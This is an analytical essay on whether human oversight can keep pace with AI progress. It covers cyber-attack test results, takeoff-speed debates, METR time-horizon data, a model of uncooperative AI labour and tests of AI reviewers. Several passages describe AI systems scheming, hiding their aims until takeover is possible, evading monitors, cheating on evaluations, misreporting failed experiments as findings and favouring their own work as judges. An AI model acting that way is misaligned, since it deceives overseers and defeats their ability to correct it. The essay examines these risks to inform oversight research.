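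Results later in the year suggest that this pace continued or increased. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. AISI had expected that network to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

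Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, urged caution about the result. He noted that the models had their safeguards switched off, and that the result does not show they could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

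Deadlines for repairing software flaws are also getting shorter. By custom, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The 90-day custom was based on the assumptions that repairs happen at human speed and that nobody else would soon find the same flaw. Anthropic thinks neither is still true. Google's Project Zero, which also searches for flaws, will reach a 30-day deadline in January 2028.

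Shorter deadlines reduce how much attacking models can improve in each cycle. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 55 percent in 90 days but only 16 percent in 30. However, volunteer maintainers don't have more hours to work when the deadline is shorter. When Anthropic announced the cut, it was also giving maintainers 30 extra days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit.

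Defenders may have somewhat longer before the strongest abilities spread. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI warned that this gap might not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. If it does hold, a serious flaw that only the best closed models could find in December 2026 would become findable by almost anyone between April and July 2027.

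### Why repair is easier to automate than a strike

Before relying on a patch, a defender can have software repeat the original attack and run the program's usual tests. Software can also restore the old version if the update causes trouble. A person can therefore approve a procedure for a large class of repairs without reading each one. In Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends turning on automatic updates wherever they do not interrupt service. The UK government has used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in its own systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Some old systems can't accept patches, and the NCSC expects that faster repair will not make up for badly designed software.

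Nobody can test a strike on real people and then undo it. The law of war also requires a judgement on whether the expected military gain justifies the likely harm to civilians, and US rules make the people who authorise force answerable for it. AI can gather evidence, suggest alternatives and warn of a nearby hospital, but it can't take over that responsibility because a court or a commander can't hold software to account.

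Armed forces can reduce the number of human decisions by authorising many strikes at once. For example, a commander might approve attacks by autonomous drones on military trucks along a road. One careful decision at noon could then cover a hundred strikes, but by evening families might be fleeing along that road in borrowed army trucks, and the drones could attack them under the same approval.

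## Whether gradual progress keeps each step familiar

The road in that example may have filled with families one truck at a time, so that no hour looked very different from the one before. Many developers expect AI to progress gradually too, and hope that people can therefore check each small step before the next. People who discuss this hope often run together three different properties of progress:

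- Continuous progress has no jumps. AI passes through every level of capability between the lowest and the highest.
- Slow progress takes a long time on the calendar, compared with an oversight cycle.
- Familiar progress keeps each new situation close to ones that people have already tested, in the respects that matter for safety.

### Continuous without being slow or familiar

Suppose the ice on a lake is 15 centimetres thick and can carry a skater until it is thinner than 10. If it thins by a millimetre an hour, the change is continuous but not slow, and the ice becomes unsafe in about two days. If it thins by a millimetre a day, the change is both continuous and slow, and a skater who goes out every morning finds almost the same ice as the day before. The skater still falls through after 51 days, because the ice is almost as thick as it was the previous morning but can no longer carry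 a person. Daily tests would have helped only if the ice had cracked audibly before it broke.

AI progress could be both continuous and fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. It reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

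The size of the steps on this path depends on who is checking them. A developer that needs six weeks to correct a model would complete 26 cycles in the three years, and during each cycle AI would become able to do about another 3 percent of all jobs. The EU's AI Act took 40 months to come into force, which is longer than the whole rise from 20 to 100 percent would take.

### Christiano's test for slow takeoff

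Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes an economic test that Christiano proposed instead. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

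A slow takeoff in this sense could still be hard to keep up with. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, or by 41 percent during a two-year legislative process. The faster doubling may follow soon afterwards.

A reply to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates how quickly AI could grow and still pass the test. It assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. In the table, human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year.

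| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a single year in year 5. It rises 1.98-fold over the previous four years, and a little growth in human output would take that past 2, so this takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people did. That growth would also have no jumps, but it would fail the test because output would have risen by only about 12 percent in the previous four years.

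The test therefore measures how much AI changes the economy before it becomes extremely powerful. The original post points out that AI could advance slowly as a technology and still fail the test if it had little effect on economic output until shortly before it transformed the world.

Christiano expected takeoff to be slow because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and a somewhat worse general AI would have almost as large an effect. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception in history. He thinks the best argument against his view is the leap from chimpanzees to humans, but he finds the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make each AI system as useful as they can. When he and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2021, Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow by about 5 percent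 a year until a sudden catastrophe.

If Christiano is right, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he used to argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if someone built it with current techniques in a world like today's. He then changed his mind about takeoff speeds, and so about whether the world would still look like today's when superintelligence arrived. People in that transformed world would have better tools and more experience of advanced AI. But AI systems would also be operating in conditions very different from those in which people first tested them, so a slow takeoff would make some of the unfamiliarity arrive earlier rather than prevent it.

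### Barak and Yudkowsky on learning from failure

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that any superintelligence built with foreseeable methods would cause human extinction. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, responded with the post *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), which led to a long exchange. His main objection is that the book draws a sharp line between present AI and superintelligence.

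Barak expects AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially, but without jumps. Because AI's strengths differ so much from people's, its skills will pass the human level at different times, and no single moment will divide human-level from superhuman AI. Developers will release many generations of models, each taking on somewhat longer tasks and more responsibility than the last. People who use these models will also get better at defending themselves and at research on controlling AI.

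Most importantly for oversight, Barak expects failures to become more serious as models become more capable. He expects a model that leaks private data long before one that could kill everyone, with many accidents in between that would show whether alignment methods were keeping up. He doesn't assume the methods will keep up. People might explain the failures away or fail to fix them, in which case humanity would have had many chances to get alignment right, rather than one, and failed each time.

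Yudkowsky answered that the gap is between conditions where people survive a failure and can learn from it and conditions where nobody survives. Even if AI moves smoothly from the first to the second, he argued, what people learn in the first still has to hold in the second. He complained that some readers take this as a claim about sudden takeoff, when he means a distributional shift that exists however gradual the transition is.

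*A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online supplement, expands on the argument. In the "Before" condition, AI systems can neither kill everyone nor resist having their goals changed, while in the "After" condition they could kill everyone if they preferred to. People have to align AI in the first condition, but the alignment has to hold in the second, where nobody can safely run a test that might fail.

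Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a co-worker, Bob, whom someone is thinking of making dictator of the country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat Bob up or refuse him the job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, an option the trial wouldn't give him. Researchers could try to read an AI's mind, or convince it in a simulation that it had a real chance to take over. But to predict from the results what the AI would do with a real chance, they would need a theory of how its mind works, and nobody would have tested that theory under those conditions. If the AI had meanwhile designed smarter successors, the theory would also have to cover how minds change from one generation to the next.

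Barak replied that there would be many Bobs. One would work as an intern, later ones would work as senior staff and managers, and others might become mayor of a town and then governor of a province. The disaster would come as a surprise only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else. Barak finds that highly unlikely, though not impossible.

Another participant accepted that the two conditions differ but doubted that the difference had to matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The participant argued that showing alignment would fail to carry over requires a reason specific to AI, beyond the second setting being new and the stakes being higher.

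Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with the wrong goals may behave well while it is weak because a takeover attempt would fail, and that this reason disappears once the AI is strong. The machine shipped to Australia has no comparable reason to run well only in America. This difference answers the analogy for AI systems that have harmful goals and can plan, but it doesn't settle whether developers will have built any.

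Barak also granted much of the premise. Asked whether AI systems would ever be able to take over, he said that once models were deeply integrated into infrastructure, they could do damage up to the level of extinction if all of them suddenly acted maliciously at once. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how much evidence people will have before models can do that much damage.

### Systems that hide their aims

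Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described in the same discussion how that evidence could run out. Suppose that AI systems with harmful aims can reliably hide them once they reach capability level X, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Suppose also that these systems are allied, so an earlier one will wait for a later one to act. Researchers can then study such systems only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

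Researchers can also study only the schemers they catch, which probably differ in important ways from the ones they miss. Just below X, they will miss many, so when a training method seems to remove scheming, they can't tell whether it worked or taught the model to hide its scheming better.

Small steps do not help between X and Y, because every release in that range passes its tests whether or not its aims are harmful. If capability doubles every four months and Y is four doublings above X, people have 16 months to test perhaps dozens of releases. Halving the size of each step would double the number of passed tests without adding any information about what happens at Y.

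Greenblatt calls this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and thinks people will probably be able to study systems reasonably similar to the dangerous ones. People might train AI systems with conflicting goals, so that none has an incentive to wait for the others, or offer deals to systems that reveal themselves. But training many capable models to study is expensive, and rapid AI research may leave little time. Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the hardest problems to study, but still expects useful findings from current models, even if they show that the problem is getting worse.

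A gradual change inside an AI system can also produce a sudden change in what it does. One participant imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chances of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act when the estimate reaches 23 percent. It behaves normally for 22 days, then acts on day 23. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it acts on day 18 instead, when its true chance is 18 percent, and they have a good chance of containing it and learning from the attempt. But if its threshold is 99 percent, the same trick makes it act when its true chance is 94 percent. The developers wouldn't know the threshold or the AI's estimate, so they couldn't tell which case they were in.

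Barak objected that this treats AI as a single entity with a single purpose. Many copies of a model run at once, and several companies release models of similar ability, so some would be caught even if all of them calculated correctly. For example, if each of 1,000 copies independently had a 0.1 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 percent. But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, because they share their training and would tend to make the same judgement in the same situation.

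Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but expected it to be too fast to bring useful warnings. He would be reassured if he expected AI systems to scheme against the company that made them, seize its datacentre and get caught, preferably several times, before any could succeed, but he did not expect this to happen even once. Barak thought the timelines in *AI 2027* were too aggressive and expected several companies to release models at a fast pace, with less dramatic differences from one to the next.

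### Collier's objection and the answer to it

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that the book's conclusion depends on a sudden leap, though its authors deny this. They claim that humanity gets only one shot at the real test, which in her view implies that present systems differ so much from superintelligence that studying them is useless. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but it spent years there.

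Max Harms, an alignment researcher, argued in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the number of chances to get it right does not depend on how much the last system differs from earlier ones. If astronomers find an asteroid heading for Earth too late to launch two missions, engineers get one chance to deflect it, however much they have learned from earlier spacecraft. Failures with weaker AI are practice at a related and probably easier task, and may teach a great deal, but nobody will have experience with an AI that could take over the world until one exists. Harms therefore describes current alignment research as insufficient rather than irrelevant. He agrees that a slower pace would help, so he favours policies that slow AI down.

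In her reply, Clara Collier withdrew her strongest wording about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, but kept her main objection. In the book's story, an AI called Sable develops a way of thinking that its monitors can't follow, all during one night's run. Collier regards that as a radical break with earlier systems. Defenders of the book pointed out that Sable's predecessors had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that three ordinary-sounding technical advances had made Sable more capable. One defender granted, however, that the story includes a jump in capability that breaks the tools for oversight.

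Collier also questioned whether a fixed threshold exists. How much capability a takeover requires depends on the world as well as on the AI, including how people and other AI systems respond. Biological engineering, for example, might need long series of real experiments that no amount of intelligence could replace. There could then be a wide range of capability levels at which AI exceeds human experts but still can't defeat everyone, and people could learn throughout that range. But this helps only if dangerous systems remain detectable within the range, which in Greenblatt's case is the one between X and Y.

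The two sides ended up closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Collier claimed only that there is a strong argument that gradual progress might make AI safe, and that the book would have to rebut it before calling extinction inevitable. One defender of the book agreed that it does not prove extinction is certain, but still considered superintelligence extremely dangerous.

### What each side has to assume

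Barak's expectation that people can learn their way to safety requires all of the following:

- AI systems with dangerous aims reveal them through failures that people survive.
- People understand and repair those failures before the systems become much more capable.
- A repair that works on one generation also works on the next, or fails in a way that is visible and tolerable.
- No single step is large enough to skip the range in which failures are both visible and survivable.

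Continuous progress supports only the last of these. Slow progress also supports the second, because it gives people time to finish a repair. The first depends on how the systems behave, and no pace of progress guarantees it. The third has a mixed record. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around such training by asking in Portuguese. The repair didn't carry over to a setting that people would have thought similar, but the failure was visible and nobody needed the repair to work the first time.

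Yudkowsky's argument has two conclusions that rest on different assumptions. The first is that people will face a test they cannot repeat. This conclusion assumes only that AI systems, alone or together, will some day be able to take over, and that having this ability could change how they act. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano as agreeing with this conclusion, that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejecting the idea that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about it.

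Yudkowsky's other conclusion, that people will fail the test, also requires him to assume that what they have learned by then will not be enough. This is a forecast about the state of a science at an unknown date, and the distinction between Before and After does not establish it. His other arguments for it concern how hard alignment is and how badly institutions handle it, not how gradual progress is.

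### How large recent steps have been

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time. METR measures each task's length by timing skilled people on it, then fits a curve to how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Timothy Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists estimates for several models.

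| Model | Release | Time horizon | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 10-fold in 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4.5-fold in 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4-fold in 6 months |

Other models came out in between. GPT-5.2, the leader before Opus 4.6, was released two months earlier and had half its time horizon. A doubling is a large step, but nothing here resembles a jump from minutes to months. On this evidence, Barak's description fits the period well.

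The last estimate in the table is too uncertain to confirm the apparent faster growth towards the end. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, the horizon had been doubling about every eight months since GPT-5, which would be a slowdown. At the high end, it had been doubling about every six weeks, which would be a sharp acceleration.

Recent models are hard to measure because there are few long tasks to test them on. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR published a new assessment in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated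 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success depends on judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful.

Newsroom America gives the earlier rate of growth as a doubling every four months, while in 2025 Barak put it at roughly a quadrupling every year. If growth continued smoothly at those rates, developers would see the time horizon grow by 17 to 27 percent during a six-week correction cycle, while legislators would see it grow between a hundredfold and a thousandfold over the 40 months that the AI Act took.

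Developers also see steps that outsiders don't, and intermediate models can make a step familiar only to people who are allowed to test them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, discusses METR's study of research at Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Someone looking only at public models could conclude that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, in otherwise steady progress. Once METR included models that Anthropic had not released, the record looked like a general acceleration.

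In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such charts exaggerate both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. He draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks are messier than METR's. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If the work that people hand over to AI grows more slowly than test scores do, reviewers have more time than the charts imply. But a company can decide to hand over more work at any time, and the work handed over would then catch up with the test scores in one step.

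Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. These scores don't show whether the rise came in one jump or in a steep climb through many models, but it took eight months, less than half the length of a two-year legislative process. Astra's two scores differ by 30 points because of the setup alone, so test conditions can affect scores as much as several months of progress.

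### What a smooth score shows about behaviour

A model's average performance can improve smoothly while individual tasks switch from constant failure to constant success. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon, the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success rate on a particular task was often far from half.

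Differences between fields are larger still. METR (2026) found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. This supports Barak's point that AI will not become superhuman at everything at once. It also means that a reviewer can't use steady progress in programming to predict how soon a model will become dangerous at something else.

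A small rise in a general score can accompany a large change in one dangerous ability. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Yet Astra reliably broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which Sol had never managed.

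An AI system can go from almost always failing at a task to usually succeeding even if its underlying skills improve gradually. If a break-in takes 20 steps and any failure ends it, a model that completes each step 80 percent of the time will succeed in about 1 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it will succeed in 36 percent, and at 99 percent in 82 percent. Testers who measured each step would have seen steady improvement and could have predicted the result, while those who recorded only whether the attack worked would have seen the system go from harmless to dangerous within a few releases. Gradual progress makes such warning possible, but people have to know in advance which steps to measure.

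Models with similar scores can also differ in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on these tasks.

All these scores measure what a model can do, while Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about what it would choose to do. The two are hard to separate even in the measurements. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, but a point on the chart doesn't show that the model cheated.

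The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears more directly on the dispute, because it was close to the kind of survivable failure that Barak predicted. It was also closer than Kokotajlo had expected to the kind of incident that would reassure him, although the agents did not take over their developer's datacentre. OpenAI changed its monitoring afterwards, but it had taken eight weeks to understand the first signs, so Barak's second assumption, that people repair failures in time, held only partly. The incident did not test his first assumption. The agents were trying to pass an evaluation, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, whereas Greenblatt's argument concerns systems that would leave no such record. Discovering these agents gives little idea of how many more careful systems exist.

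## Speeding up review with AI

The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could not read all of the agents' 70,000 messages and files, but AI systems could have. AI that speeds up research, industry and hacking may also speed up their review. If it sped up both equally, the world would change no more during each oversight cycle than it does now. Whether it can do so depends on how much of the cycle AI can take over and how well it does the work.

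### The stages AI can shorten

The table divides each stage into work that AI can speed up and work that still takes human time. This division is a judgement about AI systems as of late 2026.

| Stage | Work AI can speed up | Work left at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reading every log and transcript as it appears | Deciding whether unfamiliar behaviour is a fault |
| Diagnosis | Searching records and reconstructing events | Making sure the people in charge understand the findings |
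| Decision | Setting out options and their likely effects | Agreeing on one and taking responsibility for it |
| Correction | Writing patches and preparing training data | Judging the right response to a new situation |
| Testing | Running known tests in parallel | Choosing what else to test |
| Redeployment | Installing updates and restoring old versions | Persuading organisations to switch |
| Legislation | Drafting text and summarising comments | Negotiating, consulting and voting |

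Detection can get faster without becoming more complete. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), by David Johnston of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, cites figures from computer security. Over a decade, the typical time organisations took to discover an intrusion fell from about 205 days to 11, but the share of intrusions they discovered on their own stayed near 43 percent.

Redeployment can also take far longer than finding a fault. Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives the example of MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints for files. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Using AI to find the weaknesses faster would have done little to shorten those 24 years.

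The human part of the cycle matters more as everything else gets faster. In the example of the ten-day review, people needed two of the days, and a tenfold speed-up of everything else raised change per cycle 2.8-fold. In general, if people need a share h of the original cycle, and everything else, including the outside world, becomes s times as fast, change per cycle is multiplied by

1 + h(s − 1)

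| Human share of the original cycle | Change per cycle, everything else 10 times as fast | Change per cycle, everything else 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 times | 20.8 times |
| 5% | 1.5 times | 6.0 times |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 2.0 times |

Review can therefore include a small share of human work at ten times the speed, but perhaps not at a hundred times. People can reduce that share by leaving more of the judgement to AI, which is safe only if AI judges well.

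The AI reviewers also have to be ready in time. One popular plan is to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful systems. Barak doubts that an expert AI researcher will arrive well before powerful AI agents are widely used. Because he expects no single moment when AI passes human level, he thinks society will already depend on AI in dangerous settings by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He also expects that safety will require many layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea, and that people will have to build some of those layers beforehand.

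Barak proposes instead to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and repairs at all times. Review would then grow as fast as AI work, which is roughly what the theory of learning under drift requires. He adds that monitoring a system may need more computing power than running it.

### A model of two kinds of AI labour

EleutherAI models what happens when AI does most of the work of building and overseeing its successors. The model divides this work into two pools. Cooperative work produces systems that help people with oversight, while uncooperative work produces systems that are harder to oversee and correct. Each kind of work tends to lead to more of the same kind. The model counts tasks rather than systems, so an AI that acts uncooperatively in 5 percent of its tasks belongs partly to each pool.

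Johnston estimated the main quantities from published tests and, where there were none, from general arguments:

- **Leakage.** About 6.2 percent of the effort that people and cooperative AI put into new systems accidentally produces uncooperative behaviour.
- **Self-propagation.** Uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does, before any correction.
- **Coverage.** Monitors, audits, filters and corrections together cover about half of current misbehaviour.
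- **Fix rate.** Known faults become half as common about every four months, judging by five of Anthropic's recent model cards. AI labour doubles about every five months.

Developers have not yet fixed some known faults, so they have fixed only about 28 percent of all misbehaviour. Tests and monitoring find uncooperative behaviour in about 2.5 percent of tasks. If they catch half of it, the true share is 5 percent, which is the model's starting value.

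With these values, the uncooperative share rises and settles at about 25 percent. Johnston treats any share above 10 percent as high-risk, though he calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

The equations show why the share stops at 25 percent. At that point, 25 of every 100 units of AI work are uncooperative. Those 25 reproduce themselves, and leakage from the other 75 adds almost 5, so nearly 30 units of the next generation's work start out uncooperative. Because uncooperative work has eroded coverage, developers fix only about 19 percent of the 30 units, leaving about 24. Filters throw away some of the work they catch, which reduces total output to 96 units, so the uncooperative share is again 25 percent. To hold the share at 10 percent, developers would have to fix about 39 percent of misbehaviour, compared with 28 percent today.

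The speed of AI progress does not affect this result. In the model, AI labour produces both new systems and better oversight, and a single growth factor multiplies both, so it cancels out of the comparison between them. A fast takeoff therefore passes through the same states as a slow one, in less time.

That conclusion assumes that repairs speed up along with everything else. The fix rate in the model is the doubling time of AI labour divided by the time it takes for known faults to halve, or roughly 5/4. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months while repairs kept their present pace, the fix rate would fall by half. Johnston finds that a fix rate below the central estimate leads to a complete takeover by the uncooperative pool. Human stages in the repair process could therefore make the speed of progress decisive after all.

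### Bringing the share below 10 percent

Several single changes would be enough if everything else stayed the same.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Change that brings the share under 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI work | 6.2% | Below about 3% |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative work, relative to cooperative work | 1 | Below 0.7 |
| Monitoring effort | Present level | About 3 times as much |
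| Fix rate of known faults | 1.27 | About 6 times as high |

Developers would have to find out whether the first two hold, but they could choose to make either of the other two changes. Extra monitoring helps more than faster repair because developers can only repair faults they have found. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves the uncooperative share at about 8 percent. Making human developers more careful doesn't change where the share settles, because AI eventually does nearly all the work.

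The required effort depends heavily on leakage. Johnston also tried a leakage rate of 90 percent, to represent the sudden misalignment in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, developers had to increase both monitoring and repair about 30-fold to keep the uncooperative share just over 10 percent.

### How quickly oversight fails in the model

Johnston estimates that AI labour currently speeds up AI development by about 20 percent and would match human labour in about a year. On the central path, the uncooperative share rises without a sudden jump at that point, crossing 10 percent about 1.4 years later and 20 percent more than five years later.

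Johnston also ran the model with many combinations of plausible values. The share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of these runs. The runs that ended above 20 percent typically crossed that level about 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter of them did so within five months, and the slowest quarter took more than three years.

The observed rate of misbehaviour gives some warning. If it was no higher at parity than it is today, 60 percent of runs ended well, compared with 29 percent if it was higher. But every good run had a bad counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely, so a clean record could never prove that oversight was working. Johnston is more confident in recommending that companies and governments prepare to respond quickly and forcefully to bad signs than in calling for three times as much monitoring, because the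 first recommendation depends less on the exact numbers.

The post lists many weaknesses. These matter most for comparing change with review:

- It treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, although little of today's is. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5 percent.
- It keeps leakage and self-propagation constant. Letting them fluctuate lowered the proportion of good runs from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, because a brief bad period can do lasting damage while a brief good one adds little safety.
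- It assumes that reviewers never flag good work by mistake, so it can't show what review costs.
- It holds policy and the amount of human labour fixed, and becomes unreliable once the uncooperative pool is large.
- It ties the replacement of AI systems to the growth of AI labour, although human delays could separate the two.
- Weak evidence supports several of its most important values, including present coverage and self-propagation.

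One of its predictions is that if oversight methods improve, newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same older model. Scores in Anthropic's model cards do tend to rise in this way, but this is only modest support because many other models of oversight would predict the same thing. The 25 percent figure is better read as an illustration of how the rates interact than as a forecast.

### How well AI reviews work

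The model assumes that monitoring will keep covering about half of misbehaviour as AI takes over the work, if nearly all of that work is cooperative. Johnston has no direct evidence for this, but tests of AI as a worker and a judge give some idea of whether the assumption is reasonable.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes tasks ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria for human employees. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so someone still had to find and fix each mistake.

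In one failure of review, GPT-6 Astra presented failed runs in its own experiment as an important finding about the models it was testing. It had set their limit on text length so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. A person who read only its conclusions would have had no reason to suspect the setup.

Hong's November study found the same weakness in newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But on research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. An AI reviewer with that preference would approve the weaker version and might recommend replacing the stronger one.

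AI can already take over some checks. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. People still judge more varied work. In the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, human evaluators still compare every result with a professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

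Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested an AI judge on a larger scale. Inc. Russia reports that nine models worked on 15 open scientific problems set by ten specialists from US national laboratories, producing 135 studies. GPT-6 Astra checked each study four times against strict criteria. It failed 114 of them on scientific integrity, most often because a model had described work it hadn't done. Scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case, but about its quality in only around two-thirds of cases.

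The judge, GPT-6 Astra, made 540 checks, far more than ten specialists could easily manage. But with agreement on two-thirds of quality judgements, a laboratory wouldn't know which third to distrust, so people would have to recheck any judgement that mattered. Astra also judged its own studies. On integrity, it passed 11 of its own 15, six by GPT-5.6 Sol, four by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by the other six models. Astra may simply have done the best research, but that would be easier to believe if an independent judge had assessed the studies.

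### Shared blind spots

If the reviewer and the system under review make the same mistakes, more reviews of the same kind won't reveal them. Experiments suggest that AI judges have this problem. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, language models comparing CVs consistently preferred versions they had written themselves, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The bias against human-written CVs ranged from 67 to 82 percent across the major models.

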